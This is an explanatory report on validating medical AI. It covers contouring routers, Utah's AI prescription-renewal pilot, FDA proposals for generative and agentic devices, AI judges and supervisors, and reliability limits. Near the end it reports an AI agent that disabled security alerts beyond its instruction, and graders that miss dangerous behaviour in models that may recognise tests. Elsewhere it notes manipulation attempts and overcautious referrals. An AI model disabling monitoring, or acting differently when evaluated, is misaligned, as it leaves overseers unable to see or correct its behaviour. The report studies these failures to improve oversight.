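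The budget in this study is a share of the points within each scan, not a share of patients. The software estimates the probability p that each point belongs to the target, and calculates its uncertainty as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. The clinician then reviews only the most uncertain points, for example the top 1%.

With a single model, the top 1% included 72% of the points that the software had wrongly left out of the target. The top 5% included only 73%, probably because the model's uncertainty was close to zero at the remaining points. When five versions of the model, saved at different stages of one training run, were averaged, the top 1% included 92% of the wrongly omitted points and the top 5% included more than 99%. The Dice score hardly changed (0.838 and 0.840), so a model's errors can become easier to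 locate without becoming noticeably less common.

A budget of 1% is still more than 4 litres of the average scan in the study, which covered about 427 litres, including the air around the patient. Many of the highlighted points were also correct. The study was retrospective, with 45 patients from one centre, and did not measure whether the highlighting saved clinicians time.

With this kind of budget, reviewers know where to look, but someone still has to open every scan. A hospital could instead review only the lowest-scoring 30% of each day's outlines. But the budget would stay the same on a bad day. If a scanner fault spoiled half the outlines, at least 20% of that day's outlines would be faulty and unreviewed. A hospital that uses a budget should therefore also set a minimum score and send every outline below it to a clinician.

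### The missing organs that counted as low risk

Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, examined what two routers had passed in an archive at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Each of the archive's 3,968 records compared an automatic outline with a clinician's. Both routers passed all 1,167 records (29%) in which the automatic outline was empty although the clinician had outlined the organ.

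The error labels probably explain why. The main label flagged an error if any of several measures of radiation dose differed by more than 20% between the automatic outline and the clinician's. An empty outline has no dose to compare, so the result was missing, which did not count as an error. A second label, which combined measures of dose and position, had the same gap. The archive therefore recorded every organ with an empty outline as free of error, and the developers had trained the routers to predict labels of this kind.

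Both routers looked excellent by the usual measures, which did not count missing organs as errors. They passed about 38% of outlines and referred more than 99% of the 964 labelled as errors. But about 76% of the outlines each router passed were empty. If missing organs had counted as errors, the routers would have referred only about 45% of all errors.

Moon and colleagues then recalculated coverage in several ways. They called one router the contextual module and the other the comparator.

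| Outlines counted | Contextual module | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| Four often-missing structures left out | 18.8% | 19.1% |
| Non-empty outlines only | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| All records, with empty outlines sent to review | 9.0% | 9.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to a hospital because it keeps every record and changes only what happens to the empty outlines. A hospital that expected to skip 38% of its reviews would skip about 9%.

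The two routers also made different decisions despite similar coverage. The contextual module passed three of the flagged errors and the comparator passed nine, with none in common. These counts do not show which router is better, because the routers had different designs and the comparator's threshold was chosen on the same data used to evaluate it.

The 29% figure does not estimate how often contouring software misses organs. The published counts imply that all 960 records for the four structures in the table's second row (both cochleae, the left eye and the optic chiasm) were empty. That suggests a systematic fault, such as a labelling problem, but Moon and colleagues did not re-inspect the original outlines and could not identify the cause. Even without those structures, 207 empty outlines remained, and they made up more than a third of what each router passed.

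The records also overlap heavily, because they come from 992 combinations of case and organ, each outlined by the same network at four stages of its training, one of them very early. The researchers could not confirm that each case was a different patient, and no clinician judged whether the flagged errors mattered. The study is strong evidence that a coverage figure can mislead, but it cannot show how safe either router would be in use.

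### Would a better threshold have helped?

Moon and colleagues ran a controlled test on OpenKBP, a public collection of head and neck treatment plans. They deliberately damaged correct outlines of seven organs by shifting, shrinking or enlarging them, deleting parts or emptying them completely. They trained a new router on 200 patients, chose its threshold on another 40 and tested it once on 5,981 outlines from 100 other patients.

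The router was reasonably good at detecting errors. Given one outline that the dose label flagged and one that it did not, the router rated the flagged one as riskier 83% of the time. This figure is the area under the curve (AUC), where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. However, the router passed all 544 empty outlines. The researchers had emptied 542 of these on purpose, and the other two had disappeared when shrunk.

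The researchers fixed the problem with a simple rule that sent an outline to review if it was empty or if any required measurement was missing, without changing the router's scores or threshold. Coverage fell from 26.4% to 17.3%. The router still passed the same 1,034 non-empty outlines, including 12 of the 933 flagged errors.

A stricter threshold could not have screened out the empty outlines, because the router rated them as the safest of all. Tightening the threshold removed good outlines first, and on the data used to choose it, no setting excluded every empty outline and still passed anything. The problem also affected correct outlines. When the researchers hid the dose measurements for 218 of them, the router passed 133 without the evidence it was supposed to use.

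Two redesigned routers also passed no empty outlines in a separate comparison. One learned only from outlines with complete measurements, and the other treated "unavailable" as a third answer. But the first was sensitive to how the researchers filled in missing values, and both caught fewer errors on organs left out of their training. An explicit rule is easier to check, and its effect does not depend on what the router has learned.

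### Testing the router

A router decides which patients go without a human check, so it needs to be validated separately from the contouring software. The most important result is the share of gross failures that it refers to a human. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at least 99%, testers need a sample of 299 gross failures, and the router must refer all of them. At the 1.2% failure rate in Temple and Rowbottom's head and neck study, finding that many would take roughly 25,000 outlines.

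Artificial failures are much easier to produce and useful for checking how the router handles specific errors, such as an empty outline or swapped left and right organs. But natural failures have causes such as unusual anatomy and dental fillings, which may lead to errors in the router as well as the contouring software. The testers also choose the mix of artificial failures, so a router can score well because most of them are easy to spot. In the OpenKBP test, almost all the empty outlines were artificial, and Moon and colleagues say the results do not show how often such failures occur naturally.

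A related safeguard checks the scan before any other software uses it. In *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026) trained software only on normal MRI scans so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. They use the case of a patient with a metal hip implant to show why this could help. Commercial software that converts MRI into a simulated CT scan was not intended for patients with implants, but it still produced an image, which showed soft tissue in place of the implant and left out the bone.

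For pelvic scans, the software's AUC was 0.97 on artificial faults and 0.95 (interval 0.90 to 1.00) on 36 real abnormal scans, which included hip implants and images that cut off part of the body. A separate version for brain scans, tested only on real abnormalities, had an AUC of 0.81. The pelvic scans all came from one scanner, so another hospital would need to test the software on its own images.

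### Withdrawing review in stages

A hospital can begin with silent running, in which the software processes real patients' scans but nobody uses its outputs. Clinicians draw their own outlines, and the team compares the two sets later. This exposes no patient to the software's errors, and clinicians cannot defer to an outline they have not seen. However, a department that already uses automatic contouring would have to draw some outlines by hand again.

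Running only the router silently takes fewer resources. Clinicians keep reviewing every outline while the router records which ones it would have passed. A department with 1,000 outlines a month and a gross failure rate of 1.2% would see about 12 natural failures each month. It would need about seven months to collect the 83 failures required to show that a router with a true catch rate of 90% catches more than 80%. The team should also compare a random sample of outlines with an independent reference, because clinicians miss some failures.

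If the results are good enough, the hospital can start using the outputs but review each one in an initial batch before it takes effect. In the next stage, clinicians review every output after it takes effect. This is too late to protect a patient whose outline was faulty, but the hospital still counts every failure that reviewers recognise. After that, clinicians review only a random sample. The hospital should base the batch sizes on the failure rate it wants to rule out, and should move to the next stage based on the results rather than after a fixed time.

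### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has set up this kind of staged withdrawal for prescription renewals. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to decide whether a patient can have another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that 190 drugs are eligible.

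The pilot is a state arrangement, not an FDA authorisation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has suspended certain state rules for Doctronic, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that such agreements apply only to state law. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This does not mean the FDA has found the system safe, and Doctronic has not had to meet the FDA's requirements for a device.

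The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physician review of an AI's prescription decisions in stages. Under the original terms, physicians reviewed every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reached a pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes continued sampling and audits after that. Patients verify their identity and photograph the medication's bottle or label. The AI then checks prescription records and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. It refers complicated cases to a physician, and patients can ask for one at any time.

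The state has since tightened the first stage. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office has to approve the move to the second stage. This is a substantial improvement because the original 250 patients, spread over 190 drugs, would have provided little more than one case per drug. Still, if all 250 renewals in a group are error-free, the 95% upper bound on that group's error rate is 1.2%, which may be too high for a drug where a wrong renewal could cause serious harm.

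TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months, which show how well the AI would decide which cases need a physician. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

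Physicians would therefore have wanted to do more than renew the prescription in about 258 out of 1,000 requests. The AI referred 193 of these, or 75%, and recommended renewal in the other 65. Without physician review, those 65 prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy. Many would probably have been harmless, since wanting another test does not mean the renewal was dangerous. But the physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so the agreement rate may not account for questions the AI failed to ask.

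Doctronic's proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The lower figure for renewals, 91%, is compatible with that result because renewals are a different task. The difference shows why a system needs testing on the task it will perform.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026, and said it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state declined, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when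 users deliberately tried to manipulate the system.

Physicians still reviewed every recommended renewal in the five-month results, so those results don't show whether renewals would be safe without that review. The agreement's term was due to end in October 2026, and the office has to decide whether to extend it. Even in the second stage, a pharmacist will receive each prescription and can refer it to a physician, much as a physicist or physician still sees a treatment plan after the outlines are finished.

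### What an audit can find

Once a hospital no longer reviews every output, random audits show how often the unreviewed ones fail. If the failure rate is p, the chance that an audit of n cases finds at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 2%, an audit of 100 cases has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 cases. If the failure rate is 0.1%, an audit of 100 cases has less than a 10% chance of finding one.

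If auditors recognise only 70% of failures, the chance of finding at least one failure in 100 audited cases falls from 87% to 76%. Auditors who draw their own outline before seeing the software's should miss fewer failures, but this takes longer.

Under selective review, the audit should sample the outputs that the router passed without review, because clinicians have already seen the rest. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate among these outputs. A second sample, taken from those that only just passed, may find more failures for the same effort, but the hospital should report it separately because including it would exaggerate the overall rate.

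One failure does not necessarily mean the software has got worse. If the acceptable failure rate is 2% and the software fails at that rate, an audit of 100 cases will find two failures on average. Suppose the hospital audits 100 cases a month and restores full review if it finds five or more failures. At a true rate of 2%, chance alone would trigger full review in about 5% of months. Full review would be triggered in 72% of months if the rate tripled to 6%, but in 37% if it doubled to 4%. Detecting smaller changes reliably requires larger audits or combining results over several months.

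### Watching for drift and restoring review

Audits are slow, so hospitals also need signals they can calculate for every case. They can track changes in the inputs, such as scanner settings and patients' ages, and in the outputs, such as organ volumes and the share of empty outlines. A sudden change doesn't prove that an outline is wrong, but it is a reason to investigate.

The router's referral rate is one such signal. If it is normally p₀ and the department processes n scans a month, a common rule is to investigate any month outside

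p₀ ± 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

With a normal referral rate of 30% and 400 scans a month, the limits are about 23% and 37%. A rise may mean a new scanner is producing unfamiliar images. A fall also needs investigation, because a router like those in the Mayo archive would refer fewer cases if more outlines were empty.

The FDA has not settled which signals should lead to action. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on monitoring AI devices in use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The request did not create new requirements. A hospital therefore needs to write its own triggers before it reduces review. For organ outlines, they might include:

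- a named gross failure, such as a missing organ, that reached an approved plan
- an audit with more failures than the agreed limit
- a referral rate outside its normal range
- a new scanner, scan protocol or software version.

If failures come from one scanner, the hospital can restore review for that scanner alone. If nobody knows the cause, it is safer to restore review everywhere. Staff should also recheck outlines used since the last satisfactory audit, because some of those patients may still be having treatment and their plans can be corrected. The reviews and rechecks require enough trained people to take over at short notice, which may be difficult if a department has already used the time savings to reduce staff.

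### Updating the software without starting again

Software updates can fix drift, but they can also introduce new failures. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. The manufacturer can then release those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

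For contouring software, a plan might allow retraining on new scans every six months. Each new version might have to produce no gross failures on 299 unseen scans and keep every organ's mean Dice score within 0.01 of the originally authorised version's, not just the previous version's. The plan should also require retesting the router, because a threshold chosen for the old outlines may not suit the new ones.

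A change control plan cannot normally remove a review requirement, because the updated device has to stay within its authorised intended use.

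## How could generative and agentic medical AI be tested?

IDx-DR and glucose sensors each perform one narrow task. Generative AI is harder to test because it produces new content, such as text or images, and can respond to almost any question. Agentic AI is harder still because it plans and carries out tasks in several steps, often using other software.

The FDA described its ideas for testing generative and agentic medical AI in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 (docket FDA-2026-N-7874). It is considering testing these devices somewhat as doctors are tested, with an exam, then practice in realistic conditions, then regular checks. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to adopt these ideas.

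According to Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiology groups to Trump administration*, a cardiology society had already made a similar proposal to hold AI to the same standard as licensed professionals, who must pass exams, train under supervision and keep their certification.

### Why fixed tests break down

According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), generative devices differ from contouring software in that they accept open-ended inputs, may give different outputs for similar inputs, and can change when someone alters the model, its instructions or its safeguards.

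Nobody can test every input. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms alone make more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and patients also word their symptoms differently and forget to mention some. Testers therefore have to use a sample. The confidence bounds described earlier hold only if that sample resembles real use, and exam questions written by experts are not a random sample of patients' messages.

Because outputs can vary between runs, testing each case once is not enough. Suppose two chatbots each give safe advice 90% of the time on 100 test cases. One always fails on the same ten cases, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any attempt at any case. If testers run every case ten times, the first chatbot still fails on only ten cases, but the second fails at least once on about 65. A manufacturer could perhaps exclude those ten cases from the first chatbot's intended use, but it could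 not do this for the second, which can fail on any case. Repeating the tests does not turn 100 cases into 1,000 independent ones, and for the first chatbot it adds no information about new cases.

A question may also have many acceptable answers, and a fluent, mostly correct answer can contain one invented fact (a hallucination). An FDA advisory committee recommended that evaluations before release cover hallucination rates, error rates, the severity of errors and the repeatability of results.

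The committee noted that manufacturers may struggle to provide this information if their device relies on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, built by another company. Manufacturers may not know whether the model's training data included the test questions, which would inflate the score. The developer may also change the model without telling them.

The FDA would therefore evaluate the finished device as configured for real use, not the foundation model alone. It also suggests letting model developers voluntarily file confidential information that device manufacturers could cite in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" it, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*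 (2026).

### Ranking the risk

The FDA suggests ranking each function on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts, on four levels: it gives information, directs someone towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The table shows some of the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them.

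| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not move a firm recommendation down the first scale. Advice to patients may rank higher on the second scale than the same advice to doctors, because patients are less able to check it. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA is also concerned about measurements and laboratory tests whose results users may be unable to check.

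The FDA would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as harmful. Otherwise, a chatbot could get a perfect safety score by sending everyone to hospital. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales with the risk standard ISO 14971. The first scale corresponds to the likelihood of harm, because people have less chance to stop an error as software acts more independently, and the second corresponds to its severity. But the third step on the first scale, acting under supervision, could mean that a clinician confirms each action or only watches over many patients at once. The software's error rate matters much more if the clinician only watches.

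Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not yet specified how much evidence manufacturers would need for each level of risk, or how the levels relate to the existing device classes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two-scale approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

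### An exam with ten parts

The exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would test the device on many prepared cases without involving patients. Manufacturers would choose from ten elements according to the device's intended use and risk. The examples in the table are based on Innolitics' account.

| Group | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | The device reassures a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
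| Safety | Staying within its permitted use | A user talks it into giving other advice, or it refuses a reasonable request |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | It sounds confident about outdated or disputed information |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | It overlooks a dangerous drug interaction |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | It settles on a diagnosis before asking enough questions |
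| Clinical skill | Calculation | It gets a dose wrong for the patient's weight or kidney function |
| Clinical skill | Communication | It pressures patients or uses words they don't understand |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Its advice changes when the user rewords the question |
| Generalisability | Performance in different groups | It does worse with some accents or levels of literacy |
| Agentic skill | Carrying out tasks safely | It takes an irreversible action without a human check |

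Each relevant element needs its own minimum score, just as each organ does in contouring. A single overall score could hide a serious weakness. For example, a device that scored 95% on nine elements and 40% on recognising emergencies would still average 89.5%.

A good medical exam score is also weaker evidence about untested cases for an AI than for a doctor. An exam can be short because a person who answers hard questions correctly can usually handle easier ones, but an AI may solve a difficult case and then fail on a simple one with unusual wording.

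The FDA is considering letting independent organisations run some of the tests and maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics favours a common exam because it would let the FDA compare products directly. Developers could tailor their products to the exam, however, and Dr Badano, who spoke at an FDA advisory meeting, gave a similar warning about benchmarks. The exam would therefore need a steady supply of new, private questions.

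### From stored cases to real patients

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would show how the device performs in real or realistic use. Innolitics lists five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients to the device:

1. Retrospective evaluation tests the device on stored information from real patients, with artificial cases added where real ones are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment is another name for silent running, where nobody providing care sees the outputs.
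3. Standardised patient interactions have trained actors play patients.
4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the outputs came from.
5. A prospective study follows real patients who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says it might not require a prospective study for every device. The first two forms would be quite informative for contouring software, because it needs only the scan. They are less useful for a chatbot that interviews patients. A stored record contains answers only to the questions a doctor asked, so testers have no answer to give if the chatbot asks something else. Actors can answer new questions, but they know their character's medical history and may describe it more clearly than a frightened patient would.

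Shadow deployment also cannot show how an agent responds to the results of its own actions. For example, if an agent orders a kidney test to choose a drug dose, the laboratory never receives the order, so testers see the order but not how the agent would use the result. A simulated hospital system could supply the result, but testers would have to show that it behaves like the real one.

Errors can also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task correctly only about 90% of the time. Testers should score complete tasks as well as individual steps. They should also read the log of the agent's actions, because an agent may skip a necessary kidney test and still choose the right dose by luck. Covington notes that the FDA has not proposed a separate framework for agents, but has asked whether they need extra evaluation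 and oversight.

### Better than which clinician, and in how many cases?

If a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Innolitics. A panel sets a higher standard because its members can correct one another, but a median clinician may be closer to the care that patients would otherwise receive.

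But the retinopathy cases that ophthalmologists missed show that ordinary practice can be a low bar. One device could also repeat the same mistake across the country, while a bad doctor affects only their own patients. Medical practice offers no ready-made threshold either, because, as Digital Health Insights points out, clinicians do not face a strict limit on how many errors they may make.

The FDA has also asked how manufacturers should set sample sizes. One approach is to show that the device makes dangerous errors no more than d more often than clinicians do. If both have the same true error rate p and see separate sets of cases, the number of cases each needs is roughly

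n ≈ 12.4 × p(1 − p) / d²

for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing. If p is 5% and d is 2 percentage points, the device and the clinicians each need about 1,470 cases. If d is 1 point, they each need about 5,900. Giving both the same cases can reduce these numbers. However, the formula cannot determine how many extra errors are acceptable.

Lenz asks where the acceptance criteria should come from. Manufacturers normally derive them from design inputs, the written requirements a device must meet. She notes that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for devices whose outputs vary, and suggests that this should come before questions of risk and testing. A requirement to give helpful advice is too vague to test, while a ban on telling anyone with crushing chest pain to wait until morning is testable but covers only one danger. A general chatbot would need a very long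 list of such requirements, though narrowing its intended use would make the list manageable.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics describes three kinds of monitoring that the FDA might use:

- repeating the benchmarks and comparing the results with the original thresholds
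- having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs
- watching for drift.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. It adds that expensive studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics helps companies get devices cleared and has lobbied for this trade since 2024, so it has a commercial interest, but its point about unpredictable failures is sound.

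Testing fewer cases before release leaves the first patients to bear the added risk. If a manufacturer finds no dangerous answers in 59 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5%, compared with 1% if it finds none in 299. If 10,000 people use the device in its first month, the smaller test would be compatible with as many as 500 dangerous answers, and the larger test with as many as 100. A gradual release, like the stages in Utah's prescription pilot, would limit the number of people exposed while the uncertainty is greatest.

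Each kind of monitoring can miss problems. Repeating a benchmark every night may reveal a change in the foundation model, but not a change in the questions patients ask. Clinicians reading a conversation can spot bad advice but may not notice that the patient left out a symptom. Manufacturers of patient-facing devices would also need to find out what happened to the patient afterwards, since someone who follows bad advice at home may never report it.

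Lenz doubts that the FDA will readily accept the trade. The agency offered something similar in earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience it has been reluctant to use it. She adds that the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers.

### Can one AI check another?

Clinicians cannot read millions of conversations, so the FDA is considering a role for AI in both testing and monitoring. In testing, another language model could judge the device's answers. The FDA normally expects judges to be independent of the device's manufacturer and the model's developer, and it says the same would apply to an AI judge. Innolitics suggests that people could judge 1,000 reports from a set of 10,000, and a model trained on their decisions could judge the rest.

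Agreement with people is a poor way to validate such a judge. Innolitics proposed that human auditors should accept more than 95% of the judge's verdicts. But if only 2% of answers are dangerous, a judge that approved every answer would be right 98% of the time. Testers need to measure the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous answers it catches. A sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about 20 dangerous ones, and if the judge caught 18 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

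An AI judge is probably more useful for finding suspicious answers than for giving the final verdict. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the judge flags 90% of the dangerous answers and 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 670 answers, of which 180 would be dangerous. Clinicians could read all 670, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many dangerous answers the judge missed, which is 20 in this example. Reporting the share of answers flagged as the failure rate would give 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

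The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Such a supervisor would need its own evaluation, for the same reason as the routers that choose outlines for review. If a device fails in 1% of conversations and an independent supervisor catches 90% of those failures, 0.1% of conversations contain an uncaught failure. A supervisor built on the same foundation model as the device may miss the errors that the device tends to make. If it caught only 40% of the failures, 0.6% of conversations would contain an uncaught one.

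Manufacturers should therefore test the supervisor on the device's own failures as well as on planted ones. Collecting 83 failures, the number needed in the earlier router example, would take roughly 8,300 conversations at a failure rate of 1%. As with routers, clinicians would also need to audit some of the conversations the supervisor had approved. If the supervisor can block an answer before the patient sees it, testers should also count how often it blocks good advice.

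### Who is responsible for the checks?

Hospitals and doctors mostly want manufacturers to do the testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Hospital Association had already asked for risk-based standards that developers and vendors would have to meet after release (AHA, 2025).

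Patients and scanners can change even when a model does not, so the argument for exempting models that do not change autonomously from monitoring after release is weak when their outputs are used without human review. It is weaker still for a device whose foundation model another company can update. MedTech Dive reports that one industry group made this argument in an earlier consultation on AI devices, saying that such models may carry less risk and need no monitoring.

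Manufacturers are well placed to do the benchmarking because they know the device's design and can compare results across hospitals. But hospitals have the patient records that show whether the device's advice led to harm. Manufacturers would need access to that information, and hospitals would need to know when a model changes. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect changes by model developers and respond to them.

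### Products with a language model

The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model, according to Innolitics. The agency cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025 (K253281). UpDoc has a narrow function and works under a clinician's supervision. Its language model handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol determines what happens next.

This design makes testing much easier. A fixed protocol gives the same result for the same information, so the manufacturer can test it like ordinary software. The remaining risk is mainly in the conversation. If a patient said "fifteen" and the language model recorded "fifty", even a correct protocol would use the wrong number. Testers can compare what patients said with what the software recorded, which is a much narrower task than judging open-ended medical advice.

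MedTech Dive, by contrast, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both accounts could be right if UpDoc had clearance but was not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive did not count a device whose decisions come from fixed rules. Either way, UpDoc's clearance does not set a precedent for letting a language model make treatment decisions unsupervised.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, also trades some early evidence for later monitoring. It covers digital health devices for certain chronic conditions and is not limited to generative AI. The FDA may choose not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while manufacturers collect and report data from real use. Patients get the devices through organisations in a Medicare payment programme called ACCESS. Each organisation must have a physician overseeing care, but this does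 not necessarily mean that a clinician checks every output.

### After the comment deadline

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, with conflicting advice. Covington warned in August that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

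Congress may act separately. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Cassidy has released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, with comments due by 1 December. The bill would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and let the agency evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. That could make frequently changing products easier to monitor, but the FDA would still have to decide how much evidence each change needs.

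## Do these standards suit AI whose outputs drive safety decisions?

Some AI outputs determine whether something counts as safe. A wrong output can also remove the warning that would have exposed the mistake. Medical device standards handle this reasonably well when the task is narrow and someone can check the answer, but poorly when the AI's task is to judge another AI.

An organ outline is one such output, because it determines whether a treatment plan appears to meet its dose limits.

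Software that suppresses alarms is another example. Bedside monitors raise many false alarms, and a hospital might use AI to mute the ones it classifies as false. If it mutes a real alarm, staff aren't alerted that the patient needs help. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparable failure that happened outside medicine. An AI agent disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too.

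AI developers also use AI to grade other AI, as the FDA is considering for generative medical devices. Before a developer releases a new model, an AI grader scores transcripts of the model's test conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes such a grader in the safety assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. If a grader overlooks dangerous behaviour, the assessment will understate it, and the developer may release the model.

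### What device validation assumes

Device validation makes five assumptions, and the three examples meet them to different degrees.

| Assumption | Organ outline | Alarm suppression | AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is bounded | Yes, a fixed list of organs | Mostly, since the software either mutes an alarm or lets it sound | No, new models can misbehave in new ways |
| Someone can check the answer | Yes, within the limits of expert disagreement | Yes on recordings, but rarely in use | Often for one transcript, but not for the release decision |
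| Test cases are representative and independent | Yes, if they are consecutive patients from many hospitals | Only with care, because one patient can set off hundreds of alarms | Doubtful, because developers write the tests and models may recognise them |
| The system stays the same | Yes, if the manufacturer locks the version | Yes, if the monitors stay the same too | The grader can, but the models it grades change |
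| An error harms one patient at a time | Yes, unless the fault is in the software itself | Yes, with the same exception | No, a wrong release decision affects every user |

Software that filters alarms is hard to check once it is running. Staff see only the alarms it lets through, so they will notice needless alarms but not the real ones it muted. A manufacturer can test it on recordings that experts have labelled, as defibrillator makers do, but many recordings from the same patients can provide less evidence than their number suggests. If 50 patients supply 200 alarms each and results within a patient have a correlation of 0.05, the 10,000 alarms provide only as much information as about 900 independent ones.

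An alarm system's effect on safety also depends on more than its accuracy. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that false alarms, missed alarms, the display and the operators' training all affect risk. In a hypothetical hospital, staff who hear constant false alarms respond in time to 900 of 1,000 real ones. New software mutes many of the false alarms, but also 20 real ones. Because the ward is quieter, staff respond in time to 97% of the other 980, or about 951, so patients are safer overall. A test of the software alone could not show this improvement, so the hospital would need a clinical study.

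The grader's test results, by contrast, may look better than they should. A developer can validate a grader on transcripts from last year's models, where people have already found the bad behaviour, but the next model may misbehave in ways that those transcripts do not contain. The earlier results do not automatically apply to a new model, just as results for contouring software do not automatically apply to a new patient population.

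### What testing alone cannot establish

Under the zero-failure formula, software must complete about three million independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses. Two papers from the early 1990s examined this problem for aircraft and other systems where failure can kill many people at once.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. A tester would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

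Fixing faults during testing does not avoid the problem, because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated average time between failures rose 3.6-fold during testing, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

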